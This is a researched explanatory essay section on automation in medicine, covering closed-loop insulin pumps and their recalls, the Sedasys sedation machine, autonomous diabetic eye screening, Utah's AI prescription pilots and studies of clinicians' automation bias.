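An invented example, which is not medical advice, shows how a sensible-looking correction can go wrong. A user's glucose is 12 mmol/L and the target is 6. One unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 2, so the correction is 3 units. The pump has already given 1.5 units, but they have not yet taken effect and the screen still shows 12. The user loses patience and adds 3 more. The total of 4.5 units will lower glucose by 9, to a dangerously low 3 mmol/L.

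The pump can respond by stopping the background insulin, but the user will probably still need to eat sugar. Adding only the missing 1.5 units would have brought glucose to 6. Many pumps have a dose calculator that subtracts the insulin still active, so a user who follows it avoids the error. The calculator can't protect someone who injects the extra insulin with a pen, because the pump has no record of the injection.

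Now suppose the same person has just eaten biscuits without entering them in the pump, which will raise their glucose by another 4. Their glucose would reach 16 without insulin, and the 4.5 units bring it down to 7, so the same override is almost exactly right. Whether an override is right depends on whether the user has information that the pump lacks, as with the ten odd cases in the earlier arithmetic on overriding.

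Experienced users seem to have learned this distinction. When one man saw his glucose climbing, he would remember a cream cake he had not counted, and then take the dose the calculator recommended. Most of those interviewed about the hybrid loop had expected to step back and let it work, but ended up collaborating with it in this way. They judged in hindsight that the early overrides did harm, but nobody measured what would have happened without them.

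### Telling the pump about tomorrow

Like Nest thermostat owners, users wanted a way to tell the system that a day was unusual. One wished for a button meaning "I'm really busy today. Don't be so harsh." Others wanted to distinguish a walk from hard exercise, as the two can affect glucose quite differently.

The fully closed loop gave users some control. Its Boost button temporarily increased insulin delivery, Ease Off reduced it, and users could set the glucose target anywhere from 4.4 to 11 mmol/L. People pressed Boost when they were ill or had ordered a large restaurant meal, and Ease Off before exercise or physical work. Everyone interviewed found the buttons helpful, which fits the earlier finding that people use an algorithm more willingly when they can adjust it. The buttons also let users give the system information about the next few hours that it could not get from a glucose sensor.

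Some users wanted more control. One questionnaire respondent asked for a stronger override because the system often kept giving insulin when glucose was already below target. Two interviewees wanted to tell the system about a big meal without counting carbohydrates. But one of them wanted full automation on evenings out, when he had no idea what was in the food.

People may trick the system when its controls do not let them do what they want. Two adults in the CREATE trial, who needed the most insulin of those interviewed, entered carbohydrates they had not eaten so that the system would give more insulin. If one unit covers 10 grams, a false entry of 20 grams produces 2 extra units. This can work for a person who knows that the settings are too cautious, but adjusting the settings openly would be safer. After a false entry, the program predicts a rise in glucose from food the person did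 not eat, and a doctor who later reads the record will see meals that never happened.

Letting the system handle meals also weakened participants' skill at counting carbohydrates, as Bainbridge's account of automation would predict. When the full-loop trial ended, most struggled to go back to counting. Nearly all recovered within days, but one, who had come to rely on the system, still sometimes forgot his mealtime insulin months later.

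### Alarms that drove people away

The first hybrid loop approved in the United States, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G in 2016, fared much worse in ordinary use than the trial systems had. In follow-up studies at American clinics, about three in ten users had stopped using its automatic mode within six months to a year. Common complaints were sensor problems, frequent alarms and the time needed to keep the system running.

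The sensor needed several finger-prick tests a day for calibration. The pump also left automatic mode in some situations, such as when glucose stayed very high for too long or when the pump had been delivering its maximum rate for hours. The user then had to do another test and turn automatic mode back on. Each rule was meant to keep the user safe, since persistent high glucose may mean that the sensor is wrong or that insulin is not reaching the body. But together the rules meant that the pump handed control back to the user when glucose was difficult to manage, sometimes in the middle of the night.

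Later designs needed less work from users. Newer sensors arrive calibrated from the factory, so most users no longer need routine finger-pricks. Control-IQ stays on when glucose is high and gives a correction dose, and it resumes by itself after a gap in sensor data. Medtronic's 780G also corrects high glucose automatically and leaves automatic mode less often than its predecessor.

The high rates of use in the trials do not prove that these changes solved the problem. The toddlers' 97.5 per cent covers three days under remote supervision, and participants in the overnight trials could ring a support line at any hour. *Exploring the Use of Hybrid Closed‐Loop Systems in People With Type 1* (2026), which comes closer to ordinary care, reports interviews with 14 users and 12 partners from a pilot in England's National Health Service. They described large benefits but also technical difficulties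 and a period of trial and error. Some alarms are unavoidable. Three users of the full loop woke at night to warnings of low glucose, and two of them solved this by raising their overnight target, which addressed the lows themselves rather than just silencing the alarm.

### When the pump stops, or gives too much

False alarms can also cause harm. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that Tandem's Mobi pumps could sound an alarm for a blocked tube when nothing was blocked. The pump then stopped delivering insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted it, and a heavy sleeper may not do that for hours. By 28 October 2026 Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. The company is withdrawing some of the pumps and has issued new instructions for the rest.

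An insulin pump that stops after a fault is safe only for a while, whereas stopping is often the safe response for a robot arm. Pumps hold fast-acting insulin, so the user has no long-acting dose in reserve and can become seriously ill within hours of delivery stopping. Ignoring a real blockage would be dangerous for the same reason, so designers cannot simply make the alarm less sensitive.

Faults outside the dosing program can have the same effect. MedTech Dive describes a software error in the Mobi that wrongly detected a motor failure and stopped delivery; four serious injuries were reported. In 2024, Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries* covered a phone app for another Tandem pump that kept crashing and restarting. The extra wireless traffic drained the pump's battery and could make it shut down unexpectedly. The FDA advised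 users to check that the battery was nearly full before going to sleep.

Two other recalls concerned dosing. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes software that could misjudge the glucose trend across a gap in sensor data if the reading on either side of the gap was above about 14 mmol/L. The pump could then give too much or too little insulin. The record lists 85 units. A later recall covered 122,958 pumps, according to PlainRecalls, a site that republishes FDA records. When paired with a particular sensor, those pumps could deliver an unexpected automatic correction dose and cause low blood glucose.

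These figures do not show which fault is the most dangerous. The notices give injuries for some recalls and numbers of devices for others, so nobody can calculate an injury rate, just as nobody can for driverless taxi companies that do not disclose their mileage. The notices also leave out the emergencies that automation prevented.

The remedies put work back on the user. For the fault with sensor gaps, Tandem told people to switch off Control-IQ+ immediately and let the pump follow their programmed settings. This gives users real power to intervene, more than a taxi passenger has, but it helps only if their settings are up to date and they remember how to manage without the automation. The FDA also tells Mobi users to keep a backup method of insulin delivery, and this backup, which can be a syringe, may be their most important override.

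### Systems built at home

Burnside and colleagues recount how people with diabetes developed an automated system and shared it free of charge before any commercial one was available. Its dosing program, OpenAPS, began with Dana Lewis and Scott Leibrand, who published a design in 2015, the year before the 670G won approval. Early builders connected a sensor and a small computer to older pumps that accepted radio commands from other devices. Accepting those commands was a security weakness, but it made the project possible. Thousands of people now use open-source systems.

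Anyone can inspect the program, but few users can judge the code, and ordinary software tests do not show whether it is safe. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* explains that such tests check functions and the connections between them, whereas safety depends on how the whole program interacts with a patient's metabolism. Even if every function works as written, the doses could add up to too much insulin.

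Toffanin (2020) ran AndroidAPS, a phone version of OpenAPS, on the Virginia and Padova simulator. The tests varied the simulated patients' sensitivity to insulin by 30 per cent in either direction. The most promising configurations were also tested with meal doses that were 50 per cent too large or too small, and with doses taken 15 minutes before or after the meal. The program worked well in these simulations. People had already been using such systems for years by then, although simulation testing usually comes first.

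The CREATE trial later provided the strongest evidence, finding a gain in time in range as large as that of commercial systems. But its participants received a ready-built system, training and round-the-clock support from staff. They thought that building one from scratch would be hard, and they made little use of the online community meant to imitate the help home builders give one another. One adult lost the wireless connection between the devices at least once a day. The trial shows that the program can work well for people with this support, but it is weaker evidence of how well the program works for someone who assembles it alone.

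People who build their own systems also take on risks that a manufacturer would normally be responsible for. In 2019 the FDA warned against unauthorised systems after a patient received repeated insulin overdoses. An unapproved program had converted the sensor's signal into wrong glucose values, which an automated system then used to set doses. In 2023 the agency cleared Tidepool Loop, a version of another home-built program, which gives users a way to get similar software from a company that is responsible for it.

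Many people cannot choose any of these systems, however much they trust them. When Burnside and colleagues interviewed participants, New Zealand did not fund continuous glucose sensors. Parents had turned to crowdfunding and sponsorship, rationed the sensors they could afford and felt guilty after scolding a child for knocking one off. Some participants had to convince a health professional that they could manage a pump before they got one. Participants generally hoped to keep using automated insulin after the trial, although one adolescent had found the change overwhelming and withdrawn. Families who could not afford the sensors could lose the automation when the trial ended.

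## Machines that sedate, diagnose and prescribe

People with diabetes run their own pumps and can learn to judge each dose. A sedated patient can't do that, and someone who gets a prescription from an app has little to compare it with. Both usually depend on a clinician to catch the machine's mistakes. Sedasys, an American sedation machine, could be used only with an anaesthetist close by. A later eye test for people with diabetes works without a specialist, and Utah now lets software prescribe medicines and is reducing doctors' checks in stages.

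### A machine that could only reduce the dose

Sedasys gave the drug propofol to people having a colonoscopy or gastroscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera into the bowel or stomach. Propofol acts and wears off quickly, but slightly too much can stop a patient's breathing, and it has no antidote. Its American label therefore allows only people trained in general anaesthesia to give it. Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary made Sedasys, wanted a gastroenterologist and a nurse to be able to give it instead.

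The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013) describes how the machine worked. A clinician entered a dose rate, and the machine gave a starting dose over three minutes, then continued at the entered rate. It tracked the patient's blood oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also tested alertness by playing a spoken prompt and vibrating a handset, which the patient had to squeeze in reply. It responded to falling oxygen as follows:

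| Blood oxygen | What Sedasys did |
|---|---|
| 96% or more | Supplied 2 litres of oxygen a minute |
| Below 96% | Raised the oxygen to 8 litres |
| 92% | Sounded a caution, paused the propofol and later resumed at a lower rate |
| 88% | Raised the oxygen to 12 litres |
| 85% | Sounded a warning and stopped the propofol until a clinician restarted it |

The machine could cut the dose by itself, but only a person could raise it. Clinicians could also press a button for a small extra dose, and did so in 77 per cent of the colonoscopies in the main trial. The button worked even when the machine had stopped the drug because of low oxygen, so clinicians could override the machine's main protection, although a warning appeared first.

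### What the trial found

The trial took place at eight American centres in 2007 and enrolled 1,000 patients. Sedasys sedated 496 of them, and the other 504 received the usual combination of a sedative and an opioid. The table gives the results for colonoscopies, except for the last row, which covers all patients.

| Measure | Sedasys | Usual sedation |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose blood oxygen fell below 90% for over 15 seconds | 5% | 15% |
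| Average recovery time | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Doctors' satisfaction out of 100 | 92 | 76 |
| Patients' satisfaction out of 100 | 93 | 91 |
| Patients who became more deeply sedated than intended | 2.4% | 1.0% |

The main measure combined how far and how long oxygen fell. Sedasys did significantly better on it in colonoscopies but not in gastroscopies.

The last row worried the FDA most. Twelve Sedasys patients and five in the other group became too deeply sedated, and some did not respond properly even to a painful squeeze of the shoulder. These episodes were brief, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance, but they were emergencies that a team without anaesthetic training might handle badly. On the day of the approval, Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013) said in its headline that the machine "reduces risks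 associated with oversedation". That is defensible if it refers to low oxygen, but a reader could easily take it to mean that patients were less likely to become too deeply sedated.

None of the 496 Sedasys patients died or went to hospital because of the sedation. The arithmetic used earlier for driverless taxis therefore rules out a rate of such events above about 0.6 per cent. That limit is too high for a routine procedure that millions of healthy people undergo each year.

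### Approval with an anaesthetist on site

In May 2009 a panel of outside advisers voted 8 to 2 for approval of Sedasys with conditions. But the FDA refused the application in 2010, and AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* reports that the company appealed. The American Society of Anesthesiologists backed the refusal. Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* lists the society's concerns, including a lack of safety data and the machine's inability to prevent or manage a loss of consciousness.

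In May 2013, the FDA approved Sedasys only for minimal to moderate sedation of healthy or mildly ill adults during the two camera procedures. The person giving the sedation needed special training and could have no other task during the procedure. An anaesthesia professional also had to be on site and immediately available.

The company could have had the last restriction removed by completing two follow-up studies. One would have checked, in 866 patients, whether trained users responded to every alarm, and a single confirmed failure to respond would have kept the restriction in place. The other would have followed 7,430 patients to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that an anaesthetist had to rescue no more than one in 1,000. The FDA lists both studies as terminated. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling the machine in 2016 after poor sales, so nobody learned whether gastroenterology teams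 could have used it safely on their own.

### Why Sedasys failed

*Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, a 2018 review, suggests that safety, the quality of the sedation or money could explain the machine's failure. Many accounts instead blame anaesthetists, who stood to lose work. Their society's opposition probably helped to delay the machine and may have discouraged hospitals from buying it. But the 12 patients who became too deeply sedated gave the FDA its own reason for caution, and the advisory panel had voted for approval even after hearing the society's objections.

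The cost explanation is closely tied to the approval conditions. According to press reports, Sedasys cost about $150 to $200 per procedure, while an anaesthetist could add up to $2,000. A clinic that still needed an anaesthetist on site would save much less than the difference. A large hospital could have one anaesthetist cover several rooms, but insurers often paid for the anaesthetist separately, so the hospital would pay for the machine and the insurer would keep the savings.

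The narrow permitted use also shrank the market, since a clinic needed another arrangement for every patient with a serious illness. Even for the patients who qualified, the sedation may have been lighter than doctors wanted. Becker's ASC Review's *Sedasys launches computer assisted personalized sedation system* quotes Randy Hickle, the anaesthetist who had the idea for the machine, as saying that anaesthetists typically use propofol for deep sedation, which Sedasys did not aim to provide.

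The trial could not reveal this problem because it compared Sedasys with the older drugs. While the company was seeking approval, American practice was moving towards sedation by anaesthetists, who attended more than 30 per cent of these procedures by 2009, up from about 14 per cent in 2003. Doctors who preferred Sedasys to the older drugs might still have preferred an anaesthetist.

The most convincing explanation is that Sedasys offered lighter sedation than anesthesia professionals, its strongest competitors, but hospitals still had to have one on site. This restriction also made it harder to collect the evidence that could have justified lifting it, because the follow-up studies needed thousands of patients and few hospitals were using the machine.

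### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Treatment can prevent most of the resulting blindness, but the early stages cause no symptoms, and many people miss their yearly eye examination. With IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, patients can be tested at the clinic where they already receive diabetes care. A staff member photographs each eye, and the software analyses the images without needing a doctor to interpret them. It then either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. If the images are too poor, the software prompts the staff member to retake them.

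In 2018 the FDA authorised the test for adults with diabetes, based on a trial by Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) at ten primary care sites. The people who took the photographs had no experience of eye imaging and received four hours of training. An independent reading centre judged each patient's eyes using more detailed images. Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The software detected 173 of them, missed 25, and wrongly referred 65 of the other 621 patients.

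After adjusting for how they had recruited patients, the researchers put the test's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it detects) at 87.2 per cent and its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears) at 90.7 per cent. Both exceeded the targets agreed in advance, 85 and 82.5 per cent. Abràmoff and colleagues cite older studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly detected between 33 and 73 per cent of cases. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the test, so it matters that the reading centre was independent.

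The chance that a referral is correct depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. If 240 of 1,000 patients have the disease, as in the trial, the software will correctly refer about 209 and wrongly refer about 71. If only 50 have it, the software will correctly refer about 44 and wrongly refer about 88. Most referrals would then be false alarms, even though the software's error rates would be the same.

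The maker accepts liability for the software's diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance, so a family doctor who could not have spotted the disease in the photograph doesn't have to answer for the result. Winikoff's demand for recourse is easier to meet here than with a car, because the software makes one well-defined decision. The maker's liability does not help a patient who receives a correct referral but never sees the specialist.

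### Getting patients to take the test

Wolf and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 164 people aged 8 to 21, younger than the patients for whom the FDA had authorised the test. In one group, 81 people could take the test during an ordinary diabetes appointment, and all of them did. The other 83 received a referral to an eye specialist and education about the disease, but only 22 per cent completed an examination within six months. The software gave an abnormal result for 25 of the young people it tested, and 16 of them then saw a specialist.

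Convenience probably explains most of the difference. A clinic could also photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a human expert, which would save patients the same trip. But the software gives the result before the patient goes home, so a nurse can explain it and book the next appointment then.

Few clinics used the test in its first years. Wu and colleagues (2023) searched a large database of American insurance claims and found about 15,000 claims for autonomous retinal tests up to June 2023, including tests from other makers. Around 30 million Americans have a diabetes diagnosis. The database does not cover every patient, and use has probably grown since, but early uptake was very low for a test that patients readily accept. Patients can choose the test only if their clinic has bought a camera, trained someone to use it and fitted the test into a busy appointment.

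### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone further by letting software authorise treatment. A company called Doctronic began offering automated prescription renewals there in January 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a patient chooses from about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays $4. The software cannot prescribe a new medicine or change a dose, and the list excludes controlled substances such as opioids.

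*Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) explains that state and federal laws do not technically allow AI to refill prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements under a programme for testing AI, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

Doctronic argues that people come to harm when they run out of medicine. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle, in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, attributes 125,000 preventable American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Automated renewals can prevent only some of those deaths, because many people stop for other reasons, such as side effects or cost.

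In October 2026 a second company, Nolla Health, began a one-year pilot in which software issues new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes how patients upload photos of their face, give their medical history and check in weekly. The software can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

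Both pilots reduce human review in stages.

| | Doctronic's renewals | Nolla's acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve prescriptions before they go out | First 250 in each group of medicines | First 100 patients, with two doctors per prescription |
| Doctors review every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Doctors check only a sample | A random sample | 10% each month, plus every side effect or case referred to a doctor |

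ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports that Nolla's first two stages must last at least four and eight weeks, respectively. To move on, the company needs 95 per cent agreement with the doctors, no serious harm to patients and the state's written approval. If something goes badly wrong, doctors must go back to approving every prescription.

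### What 100 clean cases can rule out

If the first 100 acne prescriptions contain no errors, the calculation used for driverless taxis gives an upper limit of about 3 per cent for the true error rate, with 95 per cent confidence. After 500 error-free prescriptions, the limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. Software that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would still have a 90 per cent chance of seriously harming none of the first 100 patients, and about a 61 per cent chance of seriously harming none of the first 500.

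The agreement target is also less demanding than it looks. If only 92 per cent of the software's prescriptions deserved a doctor's approval, it would have nearly a one-in-five chance of meeting the target of 95 out of 100. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested the software on more than 10,000 cases. Those tests may have been a better check on common errors, but they could not show how real patients would answer the questions or photograph themselves at home.

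Checking a sample of prescriptions later can also miss rare mistakes. If the software issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are wrong, a random 10 per cent sample has only about a 41 per cent chance of including any of them. Reviewing every reported side effect helps if patients recognise the problem and report it.

These limits are tolerable for acne creams, because most mistakes cause irritation or delay effective treatment, and patients can stop using the cream. They would be much less acceptable for a heart medicine. Doctronic's original agreement let the software move to the second stage after 250 renewals in total, which averages little more than one for each medicine on its list. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the threshold now applies separately to each group of medicines. The state also removed two drugs from the list,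 including flecainide, a treatment for irregular heartbeat that can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms.

The first results have accumulated slowly. Nonalgorithmic cites state data showing that patients made 2,317 renewal requests between January and September 2026 and that the software completed fewer than 600. If only completed renewals count towards the thresholds, at most two groups of medicines can have reached 250. The company says that its software agreed with doctors 97 per cent of the time and that no patient came to harm.

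### The doctors' objections and the state's reply

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the renewal pilot. The board advises the state on licensing doctors, but it learned of the agreement only after the service had started. It argued that a renewal is a medical decision, because a doctor uses it to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check that the medicine still works. Without this reassessment, patients could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

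Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that other critics think the software may miss warning signs a doctor would notice. They also fear that people with an addiction could manipulate the system, though excluding controlled substances removes much of that risk.

The state replied the next day and refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says several medical professionals had reviewed the plan and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. The software must ask about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and pass complicated cases to a doctor. Patients also have to see a clinician regularly.

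This reply answered the charge that the pilot posed an immediate danger, but it relied on a safeguard that the pilot was designed to remove. The board was also right that the state should have consulted it earlier. The board has since set up a working group that reviews proposed AI pilots with state officials, and KSL reports that board members helped develop the acne pilot.

Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, calls Utah's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook" in the title of *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026). *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that he and other experts do not necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. A doctor qualifies through years of supervised work with many kinds of patient, whereas Nolla's software could leave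 its first stage in a month. But a doctor's licence covers almost all of medicine, while the software can treat only one condition with a short list of drugs.

Liability is arranged differently from the eye test. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service, and the companies must have insurance or enough money to cover claims. According to Drug Topics (2026), Doctronic has acknowledged that it and its doctors are liable for any problems the software causes. Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, but in the last stage that doctor may never have seen the prescription or the patient before the medicine goes out.

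### What Americans want from AI in medicine

*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. Sixty per cent were uncomfortable with AI being used in their own care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30 per cent were comfortable.

Acceptance was much higher when a person made the final check. AI translation for a patient was acceptable to 52 per cent if a human reviewed it, and to a further 26 per cent without review. About half or more were open to AI analysing scans and laboratory tests with human review. Only 5 per cent would let AI decide insurance claims alone, and 46 per cent wanted it to have no part in them.

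Income also mattered, with 86 per cent of upper-income adults open to AI handling prescription refills, with or without review, compared with 59 per cent of lower-income adults. Utah's officials and the companies justify the pilots partly by the cost of care and the difficulty of getting an appointment. Lower-income patients, who have the most to gain from cheaper care, may therefore be the least willing to try it. They may also suspect that they will be given software while richer patients continue to see doctors.

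### Whether the reviewing doctor catches mistakes

The public's preference, like the first stage in Utah, relies on a clinician to notice when the machine is wrong. Researchers call the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured it by asking 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

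| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. The task was to choose a category on a standard scale, so not every error would have meant a missed cancer.

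Explaining an AI model's advice may not help doctors spot its mistakes. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 clinicians, who diagnosed patients with breathing failure from written cases. The clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had used, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the small improvement could be due to chance. Some of the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the diagnosis, but many clinicians did not take this as a warning.

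Training in AI does not remove the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. All could consult a language model's advice on six written cases. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors who received accurate advice.

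Wrong advice was unusually common in these experiments, and no real patient was at risk. At work, doctors might check the advice more carefully, or they might check it less carefully because they are in a hurry and have seen the system succeed many times. An older study by Goddard and colleagues (2014) tested a task closer to the one in Utah. In it, 26 British family doctors made 20 hypothetical prescribing decisions. Computer advice raised the share they got right from 50 to 58 per cent, but in 5 per cent of cases it led a doctor to change a correct decision to a wrong one.

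Well-designed teamwork can also succeed in practice. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists working with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two human readers. The AI sorted the scans by risk, and two radiologists still read those with the highest risk. Automation bias makes a doctor's approval weaker protection in exactly the cases where the machine has made a mistake, but it does not mean that adding AI makes doctors worse overall.

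This matters for Utah's agreement targets. Suppose the software gets 5 per cent of prescriptions wrong and the reviewing doctor notices only a fifth of those errors. The doctor will then object to one prescription in 100, and the company can report 99 per cent agreement. Excellent software with a careful reviewer could produce the same figure. Having two doctors review each acne prescription separately helps, but both start from the software's answer, so the same plausible mistake may mislead both.

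Long use of AI may also weaken the skills that reviewers need, as Bainbridge predicted for factory operators. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies these doctors performed without AI, the share of patients in whom they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the centres could explain some of the fall.

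Utah could get better evidence from the doctors it already requires to review the software's prescriptions. Some could assess patients before seeing the prescription, so that it wouldn't influence their judgment. The state could also have auditors add known errors to the review queue and count how many the doctors catch, with a safeguard to stop those prescriptions from reaching a pharmacy. If the doctors approved most of the planted errors, their agreement with the software would be a poor reason to let it prescribe alone.
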